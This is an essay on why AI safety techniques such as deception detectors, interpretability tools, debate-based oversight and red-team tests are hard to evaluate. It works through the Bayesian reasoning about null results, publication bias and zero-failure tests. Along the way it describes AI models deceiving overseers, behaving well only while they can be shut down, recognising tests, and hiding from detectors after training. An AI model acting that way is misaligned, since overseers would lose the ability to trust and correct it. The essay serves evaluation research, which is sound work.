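# Evidence for AI safety techniques that are hard to measure

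## Why the benefit of some safety techniques is hard to measure

AI safety techniques are methods for making AI systems behave as people intend, or for finding out when they do not. Developers can measure how well some of them work with a fairly simple test. For a filter that blocks harmful requests to a chatbot, for example, they can collect a few thousand requests, label each one harmful or harmless, run the filter on them, and count the harmful requests it lets through and the harmless ones it blocks. People will disagree about some of the labels, and attackers will come up with requests that the test did not include, but a better filter will still get a better score.

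Developers of a method for detecting concealed goals in future AI systems can't score it the same way, because they would need a set of systems correctly labelled as having concealed goals or not, and nobody has one. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers also lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Their argument concerns strategic deception, which they define as a system's systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. If developers train a model to misbehave only when it meets a trigger phrase, the model may be deceiving people or just responding by reflex. If a prompt casts the model as a liar, it may be lying or playing the part. And a prompt meant to induce a lie sometimes seems to change what the model believes, in which case its false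 statement is honest.

Smith and his co-authors at Google DeepMind contrast strategic deception with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Sycophancy does damage, but it is visible in a model's behaviour, so developers can measure it and adjust their training to reduce it. A strategically deceptive model with enough situational awareness might try to undermine the measurement.

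### Interpretability and scalable oversight

Much of the work on two families of technique lacks such an answer key. One is interpretability, which covers methods that explain or predict a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Developers specify how a neural network learns but not what it learns, and the result is an enormous set of numbers. As the network runs, each layer produces further numbers, called activations, and most interpretability tools work on those. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into many candidate features, few of them active at once, which researchers then try to match to human concepts. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations to test whether they contain a particular piece of information. Steering means altering the activations while the model runs to push its output in a chosen direction.

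In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed mechanistic interpretability, which tries to establish which of a model's internal mechanisms cause which behaviour. They write that many earlier studies rely on a "largely untested" assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer. The field also has no widely accepted benchmarks. Researchers judge sparse autoencoders on how well they reconstruct the model's activations, but judge other tools on quite different measures, so it is hard to compare improvements by different groups. Barez and colleagues also leave open whether there is an objectively right answer against which to check an explanation of a model's mechanisms.

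The other family, scalable oversight, consists of methods meant to let people or weaker models supervise more capable systems. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy, which researchers introduced as a baseline for debate, also describes everyday use, in which one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

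Oversight methods are hard to test because they matter most on questions where the supervisor cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Researchers can run an experiment if someone else can tell, but such questions are not quite the kind the methods were built for. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for debate, one of these methods, is still mainly theoretical, and it is too early to rank the main oversight methods for AI agents in real use.

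### Karnofsky's four difficulties

Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on his blog Cold Takes, gives four reasons why apparent success in AI safety can mislead. He contrasts AI safety with car safety. Carmakers can crash test cars to get a good, though imperfect, idea of what would happen in a real crash, and the problems they miss tend to cause a handful of accidents and a recall. Karnofsky wishes AI safety research worked the same way, so that researchers could test a system and, if the test went badly, develop it differently and test again.

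Good behaviour and the appearance of good behaviour look alike, which Karnofsky calls the Lance Armstrong problem. Suppose developers change how they train a system and afterwards catch it deceiving them less often. The system may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving them or at working out when they would catch it. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while many of his rivals were disqualified. Only an investigation more than five years after his last win established that he had doped throughout his career. The same problem affects oversight techniques such as random audits and debate, which are among the training changes Karnofsky has in mind, because overseers can count only the deceptions they notice. He hopes that interpretability could help, because examining a system's internals might expose a deception that its behaviour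 conceals. A system could in principle arrange its internals to mislead, but he expects that to be quite a bit harder than merely acting honest. That seems plausible, though he offers no measurement of how much harder.

The King Lear problem is that an AI system may behave well while people can still modify it or shut it down, and behave differently once they no longer can. It is named after Shakespeare's king, who gave his kingdom to two daughters who flattered him until they had it. Karnofsky compares it to the Volkswagen scandal, in which engines switched on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests and emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. He guesses that regulators caught the company by testing cars on real roads and by working out how the cheating device operated. The equivalent of a road test would be too dangerous with a powerful AI system,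 because it would mean giving the system a real opportunity to disempower people. The remaining option is to work out how the system operates, which is roughly what interpretability tries to do. The King Lear problem is therefore a strong reason to want interpretability, but it also prevents anyone from measuring how well interpretability works in the case that matters most. Oversight is even harder to evaluate, because every observation of it comes from a time when the overseers were still in charge.

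A milder version of this problem already exists. Barez and colleagues discuss evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested and can behave differently as a result.

The lab mice problem was that the systems researchers wanted to study did not exist yet. When Karnofsky wrote, AI systems rarely deceived or manipulated their supervisors, so safety researchers were like doctors who could experiment only on mice. The problem was worst for interpretability, because researchers can't test a deception detector without examples of deception. Karnofsky expected the problem to be temporary, and it has eased. Smith and colleagues cite studies in which models showed early signs of an ability to scheme, meaning to deceive strategically to get around safety tests and controls. Researchers also now deliberately train models to have a known fault, as Karnofsky hoped they would.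 These models are called model organisms, and they have not made labelling much easier. Smith and colleagues find that it is about as hard to establish what a model organism believes and wants as it is with any other model.

The last problem, the first contact problem, would remain even if researchers solved the other three for AI systems of roughly human ability. Systems far beyond that level might coordinate so well that using one to supervise another would be pointless. They might manipulate their own internals so that attempts to read them backfired, or reason in concepts that people could not grasp. Interpretability and oversight could then both fail without anyone noticing. Karnofsky compares preparing for this to preparing to meet extraterrestrials, and he distrusts high confidence about it in either direction. There is at least some limited measurement of oversight. *Debate Helps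 Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues tested oversight methods in four games in 2025, and that every method's success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger. Nobody knows how far that decline continues beyond the systems in the games.

Karnofsky ends with an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, another writer on AI risk, that combines most of these worries. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, without references and using only the interviews and work trials a child can devise. The child has no good way to tell which applicants want to help, which want to please the child in the short run, and which want the money.

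These measurement problems make it as hard to show that interpretability or oversight works as to show that it fails. The difficulty of testing a technique is not evidence for or against it.

### What "there is no evidence" can mean

Critics sometimes say there is no evidence that these techniques work, but that phrase can mean several things. BMJ's *Beware evidence-based evangelists* (2013) quotes an essay by the physician Scott Braithwaite, who complained that "there is no evidence to suggest" is "ambiguous while seeming precise". The US Preventive Services Task Force has separate grades for preventive treatments with no benefit, those with insufficient evidence and those that are close calls, but a doctor can use Braithwaite's phrase for any of them. In Astral Codex Ten's *the phrase no evidence is a red flag*, Scott Alexander goes further and denies that anyone is ever in a state of "no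 evidence" in real life. He asks whether there is "no evidence" for the benefit of parachutes, which people had good reason to trust without waiting for a trial.

For AI safety techniques, the phrase can mean three things that matter.

"No evidence" for a safety technique can mean that nobody has tested it. *Linguistic analysis of plain language summaries and corresponding scientific summaries*, a study of how reviews of cancer treatments word their conclusions, uses the label "no evidence" only when reviewers searched for randomised trials and found none that qualified. Scalable oversight is in a similar position in industry. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, so there are no results, good or bad, on whether they make commercial AI systems safer.

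A lack of evidence for a benefit can also mean that the test was too weak to detect one. Oxman, Lavis and colleagues (2009), in *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 17*, show how easily people mistake this for a negative finding. Suppose two trials both find no statistically significant effect. In one, the range of effects compatible with the data stops short of the smallest effect that would matter, so an important benefit is very unlikely. In the other, the range extends well past that point, so the treatment may still work well. The second trial had low statistical power, which is the probability that a test detects a real benefit.

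Some tests of AI safety techniques test the wrong thing, and more data would not fix that. Smith and colleagues note that a detector might detect every case of strategic deception and still miss reflexive deception. Such a detector would fail if researchers tested it on a model trained to deceive reflexively, but the failure would be little evidence about whether it could detect strategic deception, which is its real job. A detector's success on the same test would also be little evidence of that ability.

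"No evidence" can also mean that researchers tested well for a benefit and did not find one. Oxman and colleagues give the example of directly observed therapy for tuberculosis, in which a health worker or relative watches the patient take the drugs, so that the patient completes a course of six to eight months. The World Health Organization and others had promoted it since the 1980s, at first on the strength of observational studies alone. A sceptic who said then that there was no trial evidence for the practice would have meant that it had not been tested in trials. Later, in 11 randomised trials, it did not improve adherence compared with letting patients take the drugs by themselves.

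Interpretability has some findings of this kind too. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and co-authors, who gave AI agents tools for reading a model's activations and asked them to predict how the model would behave under different circumstances. The agents did no better than agents that had only the transcripts. This is evidence against using the tools for such predictions, but it doesn't show whether they are useful for other tasks.

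Most arguments over whether to trust or fund these techniques depend on which of the three meanings applies. Untested techniques and techniques that have failed good tests both lack supporting evidence, but only the failed tests count against a technique. The absence of a good result should lower confidence more if a good result would have been likely had the technique worked.

### Evidence about a technique and evidence about a model

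People easily confuse whether a safety technique works with whether a particular model is safe. Suppose a company examines its new model with a sparse autoencoder, finds no sign of deception, and puts this in its safety report. The company cares whether this model is deceptive, but the result is only weak evidence that it isn't if nobody knows how often the method misses deception. Finding that out would require a record of the method's performance on many models.

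Barez and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which researchers search a sparse autoencoder, a simplified stand-in for part of the model, and find no deception circuit (a set of connected components that together produce deception). The researchers cannot conclude that the original has none, because two networks can produce the same output by different internal routes. Barez and colleagues want reports to state how much of the model the researchers searched and with what tools, and to claim only that the search found nothing there.

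A technique can also work without producing a safe model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines whether debate helps a weaker judge grade a stronger model's answers, so that developers can use the grades in training. If it does, that is evidence for the technique. But a model trained this way could still be dangerous, because grading that is better on average can still teach the model some very bad behavior. A model can also be safe for reasons unrelated to the technique its developers used.

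Developers can cite a technique in an argument that a model is safe even without evidence that the technique works. This isn't necessarily dishonest, since they may list an unproven check alongside several proven ones. How much this matters depends on the decision the argument is meant to inform, but it becomes a problem when the argument relies mainly on the unproven check.

When an unproven tool reports a problem, its result is easier to use than when it reports none, because researchers can test the finding directly. If the tool picks out a feature that seems to drive a model's lying, they can suppress the feature and see whether the lying stops. The tool's record then hardly matters. When the tool finds nothing, researchers have no finding to test, so they need to know how often it misses problems.

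## When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Philosophers and statisticians use the law of likelihood to work out how much the absence of a positive result should lower confidence in a technique. Let H be the hypothesis that the technique helps, and let E be a positive result in a test of it. P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true, and P(E | not-H) is its probability if H is false. Under the law, the likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not-H), measures how strongly E supports H over not-H. A ratio above 1 favours the technique, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 is not evidence either way.

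The ratio also shows how far people should change their minds, because multiplying the odds they gave H before the test by the ratio gives the odds they should hold afterward. This is Bayes' theorem in its simplest form. Someone who thought a technique was as likely to help as not, and then sees a result with a ratio of 4, should think it four times as likely to help as not, which is a probability of 80%. Some philosophers, including Elliott Sober, prefer to use the ratio alone because people disagree about the starting odds.

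### Why a failed search lowers confidence

A test gives either a positive result or a null one, so under each hypothesis the two probabilities add to 1. If a technique that helps is more likely than a useless one to produce a positive result, it must be less likely to produce a null result. A null result then has a likelihood ratio below 1 and counts against the technique. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, uses the term "risk principle" for the rule that an experiment that could support a hypothesis must also be able to count against it.

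Eliezer Yudkowsky gets to the same place by averaging, in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on Read the Sequences. Before a test, a person's confidence in H has to equal the average of the confidence they would have after each outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E)

An average lies between the numbers that go into it. If a positive result would raise confidence, a null result has to lower it, and a little rearranging gives the size of the drop:

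P(H) − P(H | not-E) = [P(E) / P(not-E)] × [P(H | E) − P(H)]

The more likely researchers thought a success was, the more confidence in the technique they should lose when it doesn't come. Suppose they are 50% confident in a technique and a success would raise that to 80%. If they gave the success only a 10% chance, a failure should lower their confidence to about 47%. If they gave it a 60% chance, a failure should lower their confidence to 5%.

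This contradicts the popular saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, used it in 2002 when United Nations inspectors had not found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) works out that the saying fails if the person searching was not already certain of the hypothesis, the evidence they looked for is really more likely when the hypothesis is true, and they have taken account of everything else they know. The inspectors searched, and they were presumably more likely to find suspicious buildings if Iraq had the weapons, so finding no such buildings was evidence that it did not. That evidence might have been weak, since the argument shows only that the weapons became less likely, not by how much.

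Stephens's last condition matters more than it seems to. A lack of bear tracks around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has visited, but not to someone who knows that a friend in the cabin covers up every track. Developers can end up in a similar position if they penalise a model during training whenever it sets off a deception detector. The training may have removed the deception, or only the signs that the detector responds to, so a lack of alarms afterwards is much weaker evidence that the model is not deceptive than it would have been before the training.

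Stephens also explains why the saying holds when nobody has searched. A person who never looks for tracks will see none whether or not a bear has come. The probability of seeing none is about one either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The same goes for a drug whose side effects nobody has looked for.

Logic textbooks have traditionally listed the argument from ignorance as a fallacy, with examples such as "ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't". *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound, and that some arguments of the same form are good. For example, suppose a toxicity test flags 90% of toxic drugs and clears 70% of harmless ones, and a drug is as likely to be toxic as not. If the test flags the drug, the probability that it is toxic rises to 75%. If the test clears it,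 the probability that it is harmless rises to about 88%. Here the argument from the absence of a toxic effect is stronger than the argument from its presence. The ghost argument has the same form but isn't based on a comparable test, because even if ghosts did not exist, nobody would expect to have proved it by now.

*A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) makes the same case for circular and slippery slope arguments, attributing their weakness to the content of the usual examples rather than their form. Critics who say nobody has shown that interpretability makes AI safer are making an argument from ignorance, but that does not by itself make the argument weak. Its strength depends on how likely it is that someone would have shown this by now if it were true.

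### Tests that could not have failed

The algebra works in reverse too. If a null result would not have lowered confidence in a technique, a positive result cannot raise it.

Sober illustrates this with a fishing example that goes back to the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone fishes a lake with a net whose holes let through anything shorter than ten inches, and every fish in the large catch is longer than that. To a person who didn't know about the holes, this would look like good evidence that all the fish in the lake are that long, rather than only half of them. But the net would have caught only long fish in either case, so the catch can't distinguish between the two hypotheses.

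Demonstrations of interpretability tools can have the same flaw. Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds thousands of candidate features in a model, and its developers display the twenty that best match human concepts. With so many to choose from, they could probably have found twenty good-looking features even if the tool were poor. The demonstration would be better evidence if they drew features at random and stated beforehand how many would have to make sense for the tool to pass. Oversight experiments have a similar problem when the judge could have answered nearly all the questions unaided, because the judge will then score well whether or not the oversight method helps.

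Critics must also apply the same standard to success and failure. A critic who would have dismissed a success on some test as artificial cannot cite a failure on it as evidence that the technique doesn't work. Smith and colleagues give the example of testing a detector for strategic deception on reflexive deception, where either result would provide little evidence about how well the detector catches strategic deception.

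Yudkowsky's main example of someone who broke the rule is Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, who testified at a congressional hearing in February 1942, in the period that led to the internment of Japanese-Americans. A questioner pointed out that there had been no sabotage or espionage by Japanese-Americans so far. Warren replied that this lack was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested a coordinated attack to come. Although a secret network might well hold off for a while, the absence of sabotage was more likely if no network existed, so it had to count at least slightly against Warren's theory.

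People who suspect an AI model of scheming could reason as Warren did and take a clean audit as proof that the model hides its scheming well. But a clean audit supports their suspicion only if scheming models pass audits more often than honest ones. That could be true, since a model that is trying to look safe might make fewer careless mistakes. Anyone who believes it, however, must also treat a failed audit as mildly reassuring, which few people would do.

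Easy checks can help rule out a technique but give little reason to recommend it, because failing one should lower confidence much more than passing would raise it. Suppose researchers think a technique has a 95% chance of passing a check. By the formula above, failing should lower their confidence in the technique 19 times as much as passing would raise it. If passing would raise their confidence from 50% to 52%, failing should lower it to 12%.

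### How much a null result is worth

In a real test, the size of the change depends mostly on power. For example, suppose researchers think a technique has a 50% chance of helping, and their test has a false positive rate of 5%, so one useless technique in twenty will appear to help.

If the test has 80% power, it gives a null result 20% of the time when the technique helps and 95% of the time when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio of a null result is therefore 0.20/0.95, or 0.21. The researchers started with even odds, so a null result moves their odds to 0.21 to 1 and lowers their confidence that the technique helps from 50% to 17%. With only 20% power, the ratio is 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, and a null result lowers their confidence only to 46%, so the weaker test is barely more informative than no test.

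| Power of the test | Likelihood ratio of a null result | Confidence after a null result | Likelihood ratio of a positive result | Confidence after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.21 | 17% | 16 | 94% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 34% | 10 | 91% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 46% | 4 | 80% |
| 5% | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |

A test with 5% power gives a positive result equally often for techniques that help and techniques that don't, so neither a positive nor a null result is evidence about whether a technique works. With 20% power, a positive result is decent evidence that a technique helps, because useless techniques seldom produce one, but a null result is almost no evidence that it doesn't. Small pilot studies of safety techniques often have similarly low power, so it is reasonable to take some encouragement from their positive results and mostly ignore their null results, provided that the researchers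 publish both.

Stephens warns that a test's significance level, the false positive rate that researchers fix in advance, doesn't determine its power. Every row of the table has the same 5% level. Power also depends on the sizes of the study and the benefit. A test with 80% power to detect a large benefit might have 20% power to detect a small one, so a single null result can be strong evidence against a large benefit but almost no evidence against a small one. Saying that a technique "failed" such a test leaves out how large an effect the test could have detected.

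The conclusion also depends on how confident someone was before the test. An enthusiast who was 90% sure that the technique helps would still be 65% sure after the null result at 80% power, while a sceptic who began at 20% would drop to 5%. Even though they agree on what the test showed, only more evidence will resolve their disagreement about the technique.

If a technique keeps failing small tests, the failures together are substantial evidence against it, even if its defenders can fairly say that each test was too weak to show anything. For example, ten independent null results from tests with 20% power have a combined likelihood ratio of 0.18 (0.84 to the tenth power), which lowers confidence in the technique from 50% to about 15%. About nine such results are as strong as one null result from a test with 80% power.

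The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but tests of AI safety techniques often aren't. Ten groups may use the same small model, the same dataset or the same way of inducing deception. Suppose there is a 50% chance that this shared design is flawed and cannot detect the benefit, so that its power is just the 5% false positive rate. If the design is sound, its power is 35%. Each test still has 20% power on average, and one null result still leaves confidence at 46%. But ten null results now leave it at 34%, because a flawed design would have produced most of them even if the technique worked. More null results from the same design could never push confidence below 33%, so an eleventh group would do better to try a different one.

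### When nobody knows the power

All of these figures assume a known power, but for many safety techniques the power is unknown. The philosophers Sober and Strevens disagree about how much evidence a failed search provides in that case.

Sober's main example is fossils. If two living species have a common ancestor and evolution is gradual, an animal intermediate in form between them must have existed. If they have separate ancestors, one may or may not have existed. Finding a fossil of the intermediate therefore favours common ancestry, and by the risk principle, failing to find one favours separate ancestry. But fossils form rarely and diggers miss most of them. Sober concludes that the popular saying is strictly false but true in spirit, because in many interesting cases the absence of evidence is only very weak evidence of absence.

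A discovery can be much stronger evidence than a failure to find anything. Suppose the intermediate certainly existed under common ancestry but had only a 50% chance of existing under separate ancestry, and that an expedition has a 1% chance of finding its fossil if it did exist. A discovery is then twice as likely under common ancestry, a ratio of 2. A failure has a ratio of 0.99 divided by 0.995, which is so close to 1 that it is almost no evidence either way. If the expedition had a 90% chance of finding the fossil, the ratio for a discovery would still be 2, but the ratio for a failure would fall to 0.18.

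The chance of discovery cancels out of the calculation when the expedition finds the fossil, because it affects both hypotheses equally, but not when the expedition finds nothing. Strevens bases his reading of the saying on this difference. Geologists who disagree about how easily fossils form can still agree about what a discovery means. To interpret a failure, however, they need the chance of discovery, which depends on where the animal lived, what ate it and how well the expedition chose its site, and their guesses will differ. Strevens concludes that the absence of evidence is evidence of absence but not objective evidence, meaning evidence whose strength scientists can agree on. He argues that agreement on its direction alone is worthless, because scientists still can't tell whether the intermediate probably never existed or the search was too short.

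If a tool picks out a feature in a model, and the model stops lying when researchers suppress that feature, people with very different views of the tool can agree that it found something. If the tool finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the tool was to find something that was there, and optimists and pessimists about the tool will estimate that differently.

Strevens offers his reading as an interpretation of what statisticians mean and doesn't defend it. Taken strictly, it implies that a fruitless search is never scientific evidence that a thing doesn't exist unless the search covers everywhere. He allows that this may go a little too far, and it does seem to, because rough agreement about a test's power is often enough. If informed people put the power somewhere between 20% and 80%, then someone who started at 50% confidence should be between 17% and 46% after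 a null result. That range is wide, but a developer who wanted to be 60% confident before relying on the technique would not rely on it at either end.

Researchers can also narrow the range by measuring power, for example by counting how often a tool finds faults planted in model organisms. The measurement applies to real faults only if they resemble the planted ones. People will disagree about that too, but it is a more specific question, and further experiments can address it.

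### Silence from people who might have looked

Most people who form a view of a safety technique never see it tested. They only know that they haven't heard of it working, or haven't heard of it failing. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has worked out when it is safe to reason from this kind of silence, and he calls the favourable situation epistemic coverage. *Knowing from not knowing*, a paper that extends and criticises his framework, explains the underlying idea that reasoning from ignorance is fine when the person would have known if the facts had been different.

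In a column for Illinois Times, Goldberg describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades. The friend was sure he would have heard about it. The fall was real but had attracted little news coverage. The same reasoning works well for the Eiffel Tower. Anyone who hasn't heard that it collapsed can be confident it is standing.

Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, set out five conditions that Goldberg considers sufficient for such a belief to be reliable: the person relies on a source; the source reliably finds out about and reports matters of the relevant kind; it has had enough time to do so; the person has heard nothing; and a report would have reached them if there had been one. Pedersen and Kallestrup agree with Axel Gelfert that the evidence must also spread beyond whoever first found it.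 A result that never leaves a company's internal documents doesn't meet that requirement, however many employees have read it.

Reports about AI safety techniques come mostly from the developers of those techniques, who have reasons to publish successes. A company can use a success to reassure customers and regulators, and a researcher can build a career on one. They gain much less from reporting a failure, and writing it up takes time. If this is right, the published reports cover successes fairly well and failures poorly.

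Suppose a company has tested a technique with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, and it publishes 90% of its successes and 10% of its failures. An outsider who knows about the test initially gives the technique a 50% chance of helping. If the company publishes nothing, the outsider should lower that estimate to 23%, because the probability of no publication is 26% if the technique helps and 86% if it doesn't. A published failure would lower the estimate a little further, to 17%. But an outsider who knows only that the company has reported no failure should barely change the estimate, from 50% to 52%.

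Outsiders usually don't know whether a company ran a test. If they think there is a 30% chance that it did, silence should lower their confidence in the technique only from 50% to 45%. Scalable oversight in industry is closer to this case, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented use in production at leading companies. A company might also keep a success private to protect a commercial advantage or to avoid helping others evade a detector, which further weakens the inference from silence. The inference would be stronger if companies announced their tests before running them, because outsiders would then know which results had not been reported.

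Selective publication also weakens the evidence from the successes that people do hear about. If ten groups test a useless technique, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets a positive result. If only positive results are published, hearing of a study that found a benefit has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, compared with 16 for the same result from a single announced test. Confidence that the technique works should then rise from 50% to 71%, not to 94%. If people later learned that the other nine groups had found nothing, the one success would look very much like luck.

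A weakly positive report can be evidence against a safety technique. Hahn has studied the effect known as being damned by faint praise, in which mildly positive information lowers people's opinion. A typical example is a reference that praises a candidate only for being punctual and polite. Readers assume that the writer would have mentioned the candidate's ability if there were any to mention, and a version of Bayes' theorem that accounts for what the writer left out produces the same effect. Readers could similarly infer that the benefit was small if a developer reports only that its interpretability team "gained useful insights". That inference is reasonable if the developer measured the benefit and would have published a good result, but the vague wording is weak evidence if nobody measured it.

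A lack of arguments can be informative in the same way. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, give a Bayesian justification for the idea that, under certain conditions, having no argument for a hypothesis is a good argument against it. If many capable people have tried for years to explain how a technique would make AI systems safer, and none has succeeded, that ought to be some evidence against the technique. The lack of an explanation is much weaker evidence if hardly anyone has looked for one.

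### Explainable AI, where few people looked

Explainable AI is a large field in which researchers seldom run the relevant test, according to a rough count. Its methods are meant to help people understand the decisions of AI systems, such as doctors who use a diagnostic system. It overlaps with interpretability, and many researchers use the two terms interchangeably, but much of it aims to explain decisions to users rather than to find hidden faults. The obvious test is to give people the explanations and see whether they understand the system better.

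Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to find out how often researchers test explainability methods on people. With a librarian's help, they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. A second keyword search picked out 253 whose titles or abstracts suggested that people had taken part in an evaluation. Three team members scored each of these by hand. They set 16 aside as off topic and found that 109 had not tested their method on people and 128 had, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

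In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*, Suh said the team had expected 40%, or perhaps 30% if they were being pessimistic. If specialists were that far off, outsiders are likely to overestimate the amount of user testing too. Someone who assumes that a third of these methods have been tested with users will find the shortage of reported failures reassuring, even though hardly any tests were done that could have revealed failures.

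The 0.7% is probably too low. The team read only the papers that passed the second search, and counted all the others as untested. That search looked for words such as "human" or "user" just before words such as "experiment", "trial" or "feedback". The published list of terms doesn't include "study", so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned a "user study" and used none of the listed phrases. Suh and colleagues say that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tests with people. But they also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, where one in five evaluated its method with users, almost 30 times their own rate. Conference papers may be better than average, and the true figure for the whole field could be anywhere between the two, but even 20% would leave most papers without such a test.

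The tests the team did find were often poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers don't give the number of participants. Some used two or three experts, and many used college students to stand in for pilots or doctors. Many only asked participants whether an explanation seemed explainable, or had them compare it with a clearly worse alternative that had grammatical errors or logical flaws. Participants would prefer almost any explanation to such an alternative, so their preference is no evidence that the method works.

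Suh and colleagues compare the situation to a drug company that sells a drug without clinical trials because it trusts the biology. They are right that researchers who haven't tested a method on people aren't justified in claiming that people can understand it, but this doesn't mean the methods fail. The 0.7% is the share of papers that report a test, and the team did not count how many of those tests went well. Nobody has tested most of the other methods, so the lack of positive results for them has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change a reader's confidence in them.

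Some of this work didn't need user tests. Suh and colleagues accept that when scientists use explanations to discover how a system works, experts can check the discovery directly, but think such papers are a small minority. Much interpretability research for AI safety is of this kind. An engineer who uses a probe to look for deception needs the probe to be accurate, and it doesn't matter much whether the public would find its output easy to follow. So the lack of user tests is almost no evidence about whether interpretability can find dangerous faults. A null result would bear on that question only if researchers had looked for such faults in models that had them.

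## What a clean test result shows when failures are rare or hidden

Safety tests often end with a count of failures, ideally zero. For example, a company might give a model a thousand dangerous requests, see it refuse them all, and report that it observed no harmful outputs. How reassuring this result should be depends on how rare the failures are and whether the test could have exposed them. Measuring safety against the failures that worry people most would sometimes require a test that nobody could carry out.

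### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find an upper limit on p, look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

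p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, that bound is 0.3%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials can't show that. If people made a million similar requests a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures a day.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule of three to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Winkler, Smith and Fryback retell their main example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). Radiologists knew that the standard contrast agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent had the reaction, but by the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 1.8%, 12 times the old agent's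 risk. Lowering that bound to the old agent's level would require about 2,000 patients without a reaction. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read a report of an operation with no complications.

Winkler and colleagues object that the bound ignores what people already know. Suppose doctors expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and were 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, they should be 95% sure that it is below 0.11%. The gap between 0.11% and 1.8% comes entirely from what the doctors believed beforehand. Even the priors that statisticians use to represent ignorance lead to very different estimates when there are no failures in the data. The old contrast agent is at least a sensible starting point for judging a new one, but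 nobody has an equivalent for deception in future AI systems, so two people can reasonably disagree about the risk after seeing the same clean record.

Using the upper bound on a test's false positive rate isn't always cautious, because it makes a positive result seem less likely to be real. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negatives. Her father and his colleagues used the best estimate of the false positive rate and put her chance of having the disorder at about 5%. If her doctors had used the rule-of-three upper bound instead, they would have put it below 2%. Developers who used the upper bound for a deception detector's false positive rate would likewise take a real alarm too lightly.

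### Telling a rare failure from a rarer one

The rule of three limits the failure rate, but it doesn't give the amount by which a clean result should change someone's mind. That takes a likelihood ratio. If an unsafe model fails at rate p1 and an acceptable one at rate p0, the ratio for n clean trials is

[(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)]^n

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this formula to red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. Suppose an unsafe model would respond harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to one in 2,000. If all 520 responses are clean, the ratio is 0.77, and someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the model was unsafe should still think there is a 44% chance.

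The ratio is close to 1 partly because the two rates are close together. Kaur chose these rates because a 50% reduction is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports. If the alternative were a model that never fails, the ratio would be 0.59, which is stronger evidence but still weak.

Kaur's other figures make the same comparison at different rates, always with an acceptable model that fails half as often as an unsafe one.

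| Failure rate of an unsafe model | Likelihood ratio of 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds that the model is unsafe | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

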